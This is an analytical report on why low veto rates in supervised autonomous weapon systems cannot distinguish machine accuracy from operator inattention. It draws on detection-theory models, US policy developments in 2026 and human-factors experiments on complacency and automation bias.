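# Interpreting low veto rates in supervised autonomous weapon systems

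## What a veto is, and what a low veto rate could mean

A supervised autonomous weapon system finds, selects and attacks targets without waiting for a human order, while a human operator watches and can stop it. Air-defence batteries and the close-in guns of warships are familiar examples, since a missile may arrive before a crew could decide whether to fire. The system announces that it will attack a particular target (an engagement announcement), and the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. A veto is an order that stops an announced engagement before it takes effect. Vetoes are easy to count, but a count close to zero is hard to interpret because the log looks the same whether the system is nearly faultless or the operator stopped looking months ago.

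Under this arrangement, which engineers call management by exception, the system acts unless the human objects. Under management by consent, it acts only if the human approves. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, can run either way. In automatic mode it launches interceptors at targets it has classed as threats unless the crew stops it, and in semi-automatic mode it waits for a crew member to order each launch.

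An operator who falls asleep at the console blocks every attack under management by consent and none under management by exception. Operators can also approve attacks without checking them, so a low refusal rate under management by consent raises some of the same doubts as a low veto rate under management by exception. But Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, does not class a weapon as autonomous merely because its software finds a target and presents it to an operator, who then decides whether to attack.

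### One engagement, from announcement to attack

Suppose an air-defence battery guards an airfield in automatic mode. Before the shift, its commander set limits on which classes of target it may attack and where. The radar picks up an object. Software turns the radar returns into a track with a position, speed and heading, compares the track with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft, and sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The object is fast and descending, it fits the profile of a missile, and no answer comes. The track now meets the criteria for attack, so the system announces the engagement by changing the colour of a symbol on the screen, sounding a tone and starting a ten-second countdown.

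In those ten seconds, the operator can call up the track's history to see whether it began in a civil air corridor, or ask a neighbouring battery what its radar shows. She vetoes the engagement by pressing the button that holds fire. Otherwise, the system launches an interceptor. Some crews can still destroy an interceptor in flight. For them, the deadline falls after the launch, and an order to destroy the interceptor counts as a veto if it takes effect before the interceptor reaches its target.

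*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which specific target it will strike, or when and where, because something in the surroundings triggers the attack. So the announcement is usually the first point when any human could know what the system is about to hit. Boulanin and colleagues sort the means of human control into limits on the weapon (types of target, area, duration), limits on the environment (such as keeping civilians out), and supervision with the power to intervene. The veto is part of supervision and is there for the cases that the limits failed to exclude.

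### Four quantities from one table

Each announced engagement is either correct or wrong, and the operator either vetoes it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe a battery that has announced 1,000 engagements.

| | Vetoed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong engagement | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Correct engagement | 5 | 975 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

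- The veto rate, *v*, is vetoes divided by engagement announcements: 10/1,000, or 1%.
- The error base rate, *e*, is the share of announced engagements that are wrong: 20/1,000, or 2%.
- The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong engagements that the operator vetoes: 5/20, or 25%.
- The false-veto rate, *f*, is the share of correct engagements that the operator vetoes: 5/980, or about 0.5%.

A log of announcements and vetoes supplies only the bottom row. To fill in the other two rows, someone must find out whether each announced attack should have gone ahead. A single equation relates *v* to the other three quantities, but knowing *v* does not determine any of them. If the battery has never announced a wrong engagement, its operator's catch rate is undefined, because there were no wrong engagements to veto.

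### What makes an engagement wrong

By the narrowest standard, an engagement is wrong if the system misidentified its target, such as by mistaking a friendly aircraft or an airliner for an enemy missile. A wider standard comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that define when and against what forces may fire. An engagement can break these rules even if the target is an enemy drone, because the drone may be outside the zone where the battery has permission to shoot. International humanitarian law adds further requirements. An attack on a lawful target can be unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and Boulanin and colleagues read the law as requiring users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them.

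The choice changes both *e* and *h*. Suppose the engagements in the table above were judged by the rules of engagement, and that the 20 wrong ones were 4 against friendly aircraft and 16 against enemy drones outside the permitted zone. Suppose also that the operator vetoed 3 of the 4 and 2 of the 16. Judging the same log by target identity alone lowers the error base rate from 2% to 0.4% and raises the catch rate from 25% to 75%. The two vetoes of out-of-zone drones become false vetoes, which raises *f* to about 0.7%. The veto rate stays at 1% because the operator's decisions are the same.

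A reviewer can also judge an engagement either by whether the target was what the system took it for, or by whether the attack was justified on the information available during the countdown. If an enemy broadcasts a false identity, the engagement may be wrong by one test and correct by the other. The first test suits an engineer measuring how often the machine errs, and the second suits a court. But a reviewer who chooses the test after seeing the log can skew the result for or against the crew.

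### Readings of a low veto rate

The machine may be accurate. If *e* is tiny, an alert operator with good information will rarely object. This is more plausible in some places than in others. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat, but allows in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little for a sensor to confuse with a target.

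A low veto rate could also mean that the operator does not check the machine's output. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant. The two overlap, but a complacent operator never looks at the transponder result, while an operator with automation bias may see that it contradicts the machine's classification and accept the classification anyway. Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems, and thinks that machine learning makes both worse. Accuracy can itself lead to complacency. A machine that has been right for a year gives its operator a fair reason to look less closely, so the innocent explanation for a low veto rate may stop being true over that year.

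An operator can also check carefully and still have no grounds to object. This happened to Ramos himself, although no automated weapon was involved. He was twenty hours into a firefight in 2009 when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. All the information Ramos had was consistent, and attention alone could not have supplied what was missing. The operator of a remote weapon is more exposed to this problem because, as Puscas points out, the operator senses the machine only through the interface. If the screen shows only the data that led the software to its mistake, studying it more closely may not reveal the mistake.

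Operators can also lack time or authority. Ten seconds may be enough to read a label but not to contact the neighbouring battery. A junior operator may believe, rightly or wrongly, that only the commander can halt an attack. Rubber-stamping means letting engagements pass without a check that could have revealed an error, so even a diligent operator rubber-stamps if no check available to her could have exposed the error. The remedy still depends on whether the operator lacked diligence or the means to check, since better training will do little for a crew that lacks a second sensor.

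Doubtful cases may never have reached the operator. The commander can restrict the system to a class of target that is hard to mistake, or close the airspace to other traffic. The software can withhold any track that falls below some level of confidence. An officer may have struck questionable targets off a list the day before, and those rejections do not appear among the vetoes. In each case, *e* is low among the engagements that the system announces, even if the sensors and software make many mistakes earlier in the process. Such filtering is often good practice. But the low veto rate is then due to the filter as much as to the weapon, and is a poor guide to what would happen if someone loosened the filter to catch more threats.

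Finally, crews may object in ways that the log does not record as vetoes. A crew that distrusts the machine on a busy afternoon can switch it to standby, or from automatic to semi-automatic mode, and wait for the traffic to clear. The log then shows no vetoes for that afternoon because it shows no announcements. Puscas lists deactivating a system alongside overriding it as a way for the operator to keep control, and one switch to standby might replace a dozen vetoes. Anyone comparing two units by veto rate would want to know how often each did this.

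These readings can all be true at once. A battery might have an accurate machine, a filter that removes most of the hard cases, and a night shift that has stopped checking the rest.

### Why the question matters in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text and reported on it in June, in a story that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That looks like a move from management by consent towards management by exception, provided that the human monitor can also stop the action. The quoted phrase doesn't specify whether they can, or which actions are meant. Software that redirects a surveillance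 drone has also initiated an action.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future, so both can be accurate. How reassuring the official's statement is depends on what "in the loop" means. In the doctrine, the phrase refers to a human who initiates the action. In looser use, it can include a human who can only object, and then a log with almost no vetoes would be the main evidence that the human was doing anything. The doctrine also contains a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, which is close to a warning against automation bias.

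The binding US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023 and left its core unchanged (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive requires reviewers to make sure that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, also lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon begins to act in unintended ways, which a weapon can meet even if its operators never veto anything.

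A revision of the directive is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Washington Post, said there was no new version at the end of September. No report of one had surfaced by 2 December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new command for unmanned weapons that should begin operating by October 2027. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, but this is uncertain because the department revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public.

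*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system". The memorandum's definition of "controllability" may matter as much for the veto. It defines the term as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. That covers an operator who can stop an attack and, read literally, also a staff officer who notices a wrong attack the next morning and changes the settings.

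Little is public about how closely anyone will monitor these systems once they are in service. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials building ten AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon, including software that identifies targets automatically. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a weapon after deployment, nobody is likely to learn which of its announcements were wrong, and only the bottom row of the table will be available.

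## Why a veto count cannot separate accuracy from inattention

Suppose an inspector has only the bottom row of the table, which gives the total numbers of announcements and vetoes. Simple algebra shows how much she can learn from them about the machine and the operator.

### One equation and three unknowns

A battery announces *N* engagements. Of these, *e*·*N* are wrong, and the operator vetoes a share *h* of them, which makes *e*·*h*·*N* vetoes. The remaining (1 − *e*)·*N* engagements are correct. The operator vetoes a share *f* of those too, which adds (1 − *e*)·*f*·*N*. Add the two kinds of veto, divide by *N*, and the veto rate is

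*v* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The log supplies *v* but none of the three quantities on the right, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns. Here are two invented batteries, each with 10,000 announcements and 20 vetoes:

| | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement announcements | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Vetoes | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong engagements announced | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong engagements vetoed | 18 | 10 |
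| Correct engagements vetoed | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong engagements that went ahead | 2 | 190 |
| Error base rate, *e* | 0.2% | 2% |
| Catch rate, *h* | 90% | 5% |
| False-veto rate, *f* | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Batteries A and B both have a veto rate of 0.2%. Battery A has an accurate machine and an attentive operator. Battery B's operator missed 19 out of 20 errors, and the battery carried out 95 times as many wrong attacks as Battery A.

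Suppose an operator ignores the screen and vetoes one announcement in 500 at random. The operator then vetoes 0.2% of wrong announcements and 0.2% of correct ones, so *h*, *f* and the veto rate *v* all equal 0.2%, whatever the machine's error rate *e*. A count of 20 vetoes in 10,000 announcements is therefore compatible both with a machine that never errs and with one that is wrong half the time.

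Ten more years of logs would determine *v* more precisely but leave the other three quantities as uncertain as before. A change in the veto rate is also ambiguous. If the rate halves after a software update, the machine may be making half as many mistakes, or the operators may be catching half as large a share of them. The error rate and the share caught can also fall together, since there is experimental evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

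The veto rate does put a useful upper limit on one of the unknowns, *f*. Vetoes of correct engagements cannot outnumber all vetoes, so *f* is at most *v*/(1 − *e*). If *v* is 0.2% and *e* is 2%, *f* is at most about 0.204%. A low veto rate therefore gives a commander some reassurance that a nervous crew isn't letting missiles through by vetoing correct engagements, but no such reassurance about the safety of friendly aircraft.

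### What an independent estimate of the error rate adds

The inspector can do much better if someone tells her *e*. Correct vetoes cannot outnumber all vetoes either, so *e*·*h* is at most *v*, and

*h* ≤ *v*/*e*

With a veto rate of 0.2% and an error base rate of 2%, the catch rate is at most 10%, and it is that high only if every veto was right. Half of Battery B's vetoes were mistaken, so its true catch rate is 5%. The inspector can also establish, without reading any veto records, that at least *e* − *v* of all announcements were wrong and went ahead, which is 1.8%, or 180 attacks in 10,000.

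The bound is useful only when errors outnumber vetoes. In Battery A, the veto rate *v* equals the error rate *e*, so the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. If *e* were 0.1%, the bound would be a meaningless 200%, but at least half of the vetoes would have stopped correct engagements.

Estimates of *e* usually come from reviewers who judge a sample of engagements afterwards. Suppose they check 500 randomly chosen announcements and find 10 wrong. Their estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%, so the ceiling on the catch rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, the crew would be missing at least four in five wrong announcements. If the sample contained only one or two errors, the interval would be too wide to support much of a conclusion about the crew.

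The value of *e*, the share of announced engagements that are wrong, depends on the proportion of threats among the objects a weapon encounters as well as on the machine. A manufacturer may report how often the weapon misclassifies objects on a test range, but that rate can differ greatly from *e* in the field. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a mathematical model, applied to an autonomous weapon and its operator, that uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an object is to be a genuine target once the machine has classed it as one. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a machine announces attacks on 99.5% of the threats it sees and on 0.5% of the harmless objects. On a range where half of the objects are threats, 0.5% of its announcements are wrong. Near a civil air route, where one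 object in a hundred is a threat, 33% of the same machine's announcements are wrong at the same settings. An inspector who used the range figure for the air route would set the ceiling on *h* far too high.

### An operator who never objects

A veto count of zero looks like stronger evidence of inattention than a small one. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". The paper reports no experiment and is not about weapons, but people could easily apply its rule to a missile battery. One merit of the rule is that it requires *e* as well as the count.

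Taken literally, the rule fails on short records. Suppose *e* is 0.1% and the battery makes 500 announcements. If errors are independent, the chance that none of the announcements is wrong is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%. A perfect operator would therefore finish most such periods with no vetoes, the same record as an operator who was absent.

Zero vetoes are weak evidence here that the operator is absent, not proof. Suppose a commander thinks it equally likely that the operator is perfect or absent. An absent operator never vetoes, and a perfect one has a 61% chance of recording zero vetoes, so the commander should raise the probability of absence from 50% to about 62%, which is too small a change to justify disciplining a crew.

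How long does the silence have to last? After *n* announcements with no veto, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the underlying veto rate is below about 3/*n*. Dividing by *e* puts a ceiling on the catch rate:

*h* ≤ 3/(*n*·*e*), approximately

The product *n*·*e* is the expected number of wrong engagements. In the short record it is 0.5, so the ceiling on the catch rate is 600%, which rules out no possible catch rate. At the same error rate, it would take 6,000 silent announcements to show that the operator catches fewer than half of the errors. If *e* were 2%, as it is for Battery B's machine, 10,000 silent announcements would put the catch rate below 1.5%, and Ghanem's suspicion would be well founded.

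Finding that an operator catches almost nothing does not show that she isn't looking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A stop button that does not work removes the first, and a screen that omits the decisive fact removes the second. They count boredom as a failure of the third condition, giving the example of a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An operator who intends to reduce the risk can still fail any of the first three conditions, and each failure produces the same record of zero vetoes.

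Ghanem would probably accept much of this. The paper's conditions for effective review include enough time and access to the evidence behind the machine's output, and it says an operator who lacks them should not count as oversight. The rule is better used to detect problems with the whole arrangement than to blame the operator.

### Sensitivity and threshold

*h* and *f* are linked, because both depend on how readily the operator vetoes. An operator who vetoes at the slightest doubt will catch more errors, but also stop more good attacks, than one who waits for overwhelming evidence. Engineers developed signal detection theory for problems such as reading radar, and psychologists took it up to study human judgement. It is a way to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she acts on a suspicion.

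In this model, each announcement leaves the operator with some level of suspicion, *x*, based on everything she can see. Correct engagements usually arouse little suspicion, but some look bad by chance, so their values of *x* form a bell curve. Wrong engagements form a second bell curve, higher on the scale, that overlaps the first. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, *d′* ("d prime"). At *d′* = 0 the curves coincide and the operator can't tell right from wrong engagements. At *d′* = 1 the curves overlap heavily, and at *d′* = 4 hardly at all. The operator vetoes when *x* exceeds her decision threshold. The share of the curve for wrong engagements above the threshold is *h*, and the share of the curve for correct ones above it is *f*.

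Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that human oversight of AI depends on reliably detecting errors. They say researchers should ask separately what affects people's sensitivity to errors and what affects their "response bias", meaning how readily they report an error for a given amount of perceived evidence. Features of the task, the system or the person can affect either. The paper extends the idea from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, and points out that nobody can measure the detection of unfairness without first choosing a standard for it. The same is true of wrong engagements. The paper proposes a way to study oversight, so it is useful here for the distinction between sensitivity and response bias.

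Poor sensitivity and a high veto threshold need different remedies. A crew with poor sensitivity needs a second sensor, better training or more time, and warning it to be more careful will mostly produce more false vetoes. A crew with good sensitivity and a high threshold can already see the errors but isn't acting on them, so the remedy may be a clear order that nobody will punish a mistaken veto.

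A reader can calculate both *d′* and the threshold from *h* and *f* with a table of the normal distribution. Battery A's operator has a *d′* of about 4.8 and Battery B's about 1.4. Their thresholds are much closer, at 3.5 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average suspicion that a correct engagement arouses. Battery A's operator demands slightly more evidence before objecting, but she catches more errors because she can better distinguish them from correct engagements.

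Sensitivity measured this way still depends on both skill and attention. Suppose an operator would catch 90% of errors if she looked, but she looks at only one announcement in ten. Her catch rate is 9%, and an analyst who fits the two bell curves to her record will conclude that she is bad at spotting errors. To separate skill from attention, the analyst needs evidence of what the operator looked at, such as which displays she opened and for how long.

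It may be sensible for an operator with other work not to check everything. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out the best way for people in a flight simulator to divide their attention when one of several tasks is automated, and scores them by how much worse they did than that ideal. The comparison matters because a count of missed errors doesn't show how much checking would have been right.

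### An ideal operator

Suppose an operator examines every announcement, knows the error base rate exactly, weighs the evidence correctly and always has time to object. Her information is limited, with *d′* = 1, and *e* is 0.5%. How often should she veto?

She should veto when the expected harm of letting the attack proceed exceeds the expected harm of stopping it. That means comparing the probability that the engagement is wrong, times the cost of a wrong attack, with the probability that it is right, times the cost of a lost target. After some rearranging, she should veto when the evidence is more than

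β = ((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (cost of a lost target / cost of a wrong attack)

times as likely to come from a wrong engagement as from a correct one. Douer and Meyer give the same formula from the opposite side, for a person deciding whether to fire. When the two bell curves have the same width, the threshold on the suspicion scale is (ln β)/*d′* + *d′*/2.

If both mistakes are equally bad, β is 0.995/0.005, or 199, and the veto threshold is 5.8 standard deviations above the average suspicion for a correct engagement. The ideal operator then vetoes about one announcement in 130 million, which in practice means never, and catches fewer than one error in a million.

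An attentive operator can have good reason to let an attack proceed even when her screen looks alarming. Suppose it shows suspicion three standard deviations above normal, a level that only about one correct engagement in 740 reaches. A wrong engagement is 12 times as likely as a correct one to look this suspicious, but correct engagements are 199 times as common, so the attack still has a 94% chance of being right. If losing a target does as much harm as a wrong attack, she should let it go ahead.

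If a wrong attack is instead 100 times as bad as a lost target, β is 1.99 and the threshold drops to about 1.2. The same operator with the same screen now vetoes 12% of announcements. Of 10,000 announcements, 50 are wrong. She stops about 21 of them and lets 29 through, but she also stops nearly 1,170 correct engagements, so under 2% of her vetoes are right.

Those vetoes are still worth making. If a lost target counts as one unit of harm and a wrong attack as 100, letting every attack through would cause 5,000 units of harm, while the operator's policy causes about 4,040. Her critics would see that 98 out of 100 vetoes block valid attacks, but they would be wrong to replace her with someone who vetoes less readily.

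Here is how an ideal operator behaves at several combinations of sensitivity and cost, with *e* at 0.5% throughout:

| *d′* | Cost of a wrong attack, in lost targets | Catch rate | Veto rate | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 54% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.6% | 0.03% | 12% |
| 1 | 100 | 43% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 0.25% | 78% |
| 3 | 100 | 90% | 4.6% | 10% |

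Better information can raise or lower the veto rate. When a wrong attack and a wrong veto are equally bad, raising *d′* from 1 to 3 lifts the veto rate from almost zero to 0.25%, because the operator now has strong enough evidence to justify a veto. When a wrong attack is 100 times as bad, the same improvement lowers the veto rate from 12% to 4.6%, because she can catch the bad attacks while stopping fewer good ones. A target for the veto rate, high or low, would therefore make improvement look like worse performance in one of these two situations.

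How serious each mistake is also depends on the situation. During a missile attack on the airfield, a lost target may be a warhead that kills people on the ground, so it is reasonable to treat the two mistakes as equal. On a quiet afternoon with airliners nearby, a ratio of 100 may be too low. A good operator would veto often on the quiet afternoon and rarely during the attack, and an inspector who compared the two logs might wrongly conclude that she had stopped paying attention during the attack.

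Leaning towards the machine can be rational in other models too. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person should be more willing to treat an object as a target once a system has flagged it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that a general tendency to accept an AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. The calculation with *d′* = 1 goes further only because it starts from announced engagements, which are nearly all correct.

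Douer and Meyer asked how much such an operator contributes. They measured her share of responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about whether the system will attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. If she always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and her share is zero. In their example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the machine is set to weigh each kind of mistake as the operator does. Her share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. The result is the same whether the attack needs her approval or goes ahead unless she vetoes it, because the model leaves out time pressure and an ideal operator makes the same decision either way.

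The operator's share rises when she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share was under 10% when their thresholds were similar and 40–50% when their thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares far more about friendly aircraft than the designers did will keep overruling a machine that is better than she is at telling targets from other objects. Her vetoes are then a sign of that disagreement, and the machine may be working exactly as the designers intended.

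These results describe a best case. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is, and real crews meet neither condition. The assumption is useful because it rules out complacency, automation bias and haste, and the veto rate still ranges from practically zero to 12% as the penalties for errors change. An attentive operator can therefore have a very low veto rate or a high one, and neither rate proves how attentive she is.

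Research on AI outside the military addresses both problems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, how accurate people are with an AI's help and how often they agree with it, do not reveal whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people require. A veto rate is one such measure of agreement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a high rate of human corrections as good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates. Someone who reviewed the cases of the operator with a 12% veto rate would find that most of her vetoes were mistaken, and would also need to ask how much harm a missed error would have caused.

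### Errors that share a cause

All the probabilities above assume that errors are independent, but errors in weapon systems are often correlated. If a software fault causes a system to misread one type of transponder, for example, the system will display every aircraft that carries it as a missile until someone fixes the fault.

If a machine has an error base rate of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes 500 announcements without an error is about one in 24,000, so an operator who vetoed none of them has almost certainly missed something. But suppose the 500 announcements come from 25 raids of 20 announcements each, and a shared cause makes all the announcements in a raid right or all of them wrong. If each raid has a 2% chance of being wrong, the error base rate is still 2%, but the inspector has only 25 independent observations. The chance that all 500 announcements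 were right is then 60%, and the lack of vetoes is no longer suspicious.

The Royal Society of Chemistry (2010), in a brief on monitoring data, makes the same point about chemical measurements. A reading taken too soon after the last one nearly repeats it and adds little information. Most logs will fall between the two extremes. If announcements come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between errors within a group, then *n* announcements carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, the 500 announcements are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

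Vetoes also cluster. An operator facing 20 faulty announcements might telephone a neighbouring battery, learn that the "missile" is an airliner, and then veto 18 announcements with the same fault. She would have caught 90% of the faulty announcements through a single discovery, which is weak evidence that she would catch the next fault, since it may look quite different.

The same cause can also produce both the machine's error and the operator's failure to notice it. Radio jamming, for instance, can corrupt the track that the software classifies and also cut off the friendly-aircraft signal that the operator would have used to check it. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on programs that independent teams write to the same specification, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Here, the share of announcements that are wrong and go ahead equals the average machine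 error rate times the average operator miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates across cases. The covariance is positive when the machine and the operator tend to struggle with the same cases.

In this invented example, a tenth of a battery's 10,000 announcements come during jamming:

| | Clear | Jammed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
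| Wrong engagements | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Operator's chance of missing an error | 10% | 90% | 18% on average |
| Wrong engagements that go ahead | 4.5 | 139.5 | 144 |

Of the 200 errors, 144 get through, because most of them happen when the operator is nearly blind. The averages alone would predict 18%, or 36. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the actual number to the expected one, here 4, as a measure of how much two checks fail together, with 1 meaning that they fail independently. The operator catches 28% of the machine's own mistakes, but she would catch 82% of errors that a trainer seeded evenly across all conditions.

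The ideal operator in the earlier calculation did not have this problem, because Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radar signature. An operator whose only evidence is the picture drawn by the software falls far short of that assumption. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. Under management by exception, the verdict comes first by design, since the announcement tells her there is something to check. A second operator at the same console would have both problems. A camera could still help during jamming, because a radio jammer does not change what an airliner looks like.

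## Experiments on how well people catch rare machine errors

Experimenters who build errors into a task know how many there are, so they can measure the catch rate, *h*, instead of only setting limits on it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, using simulated cockpits, mock luggage scans and simplified targeting tasks. In most of them, people missed a larger share of errors when errors were rare. If weapon crews behave the same way, making a machine more accurate can make its operator worse at catching its remaining errors.

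### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three jobs in a simulated cockpit: keeping a marker on target with a joystick, managing fuel and watching engine gauges. Software took over the gauges and dealt with most faults, and volunteers were supposed to notice the ones it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between about 88% and about 56% of faults caught. After roughly 20 minutes, volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33% of the software's misses, while those with changing reliability caught about 82%.

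Volunteers whose only job was to watch the gauges detected failures very well under both kinds of reliability. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because other work took up their attention. An operator who also answers the radio and keeps the shift log may catch far fewer errors than she would in a test with no other work to do.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, which is not quite the same as comparing rare errors with common ones. Even the better software missed one fault in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to the conditions of a reliable weapon by giving each participant exactly one failure in a half-hour session. Participants were worse at catching the failure when they had other tasks, and in the more complex versions they were more likely to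 miss it late in the session than early.

When each person sees only one failure, *h* is the share of people who noticed it. We can infer little from that share about any individual, and not much about the group unless it is large. If 10 of 20 people notice, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 27% to 73%.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the work to highly reliable systems. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and in one part of the research only one failure occurred over three sessions. Participants trusted the more reliable systems more, and their monitoring got worse as their trust rose.

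Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that attention was central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second crew member is a weaker safeguard than it might seem.

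### Wrong recommendations in targeting tasks

The machine in the cockpit experiments failed silently, whereas an engagement announcement alerts the operator that there is something to check. In this respect, her situation is closer to that of participants in experiments with decision aids, who receive a recommendation that may be wrong.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an experiment in which eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. The software that assisted them was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, and others recommended what to do.

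Reliable help made everyone faster. But when the 80% software was wrong, accuracy fell more among participants for whom it recommended decisions than among those for whom it organised information. With the 60% software, errors lowered accuracy in both groups. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. For a missile crew, that might mean showing the radar track and the transponder record alongside the label "missile".

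Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, discussed similar problems in supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles, which operators can redirect in flight when an urgent target appears. She argued that people tend not to look for contradictory evidence once a computer has offered an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly and the software can't be perfectly reliable. That advice is hard to apply to air defence, where the shortage of time that makes checking difficult is also the reason for automating.

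A presentation on a NASA training site describes the same trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The presentation proposes transparency as a remedy, through displays that help the operator understand what is going on. This resembles the advice about raw data, but a crew with ten seconds may not have time to use a more informative display.

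### Rare targets in visual search

The clearest evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from people searching pictures without a machine's help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects, similar to an X-ray of a suitcase. When half of the pictures contained a tool, observers missed about 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

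Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Observers also spent less time on each picture when targets were rare, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the experiment. That is a sensible way to save time if most pictures contain no target, but it leaves parts of some pictures unexamined.

For a supervised weapon, a wrong engagement corresponds to the tool in the experiment. An operator checking announcements has to find a few wrong ones among many correct ones, and an *e* of 1% is high for a weapon in service.

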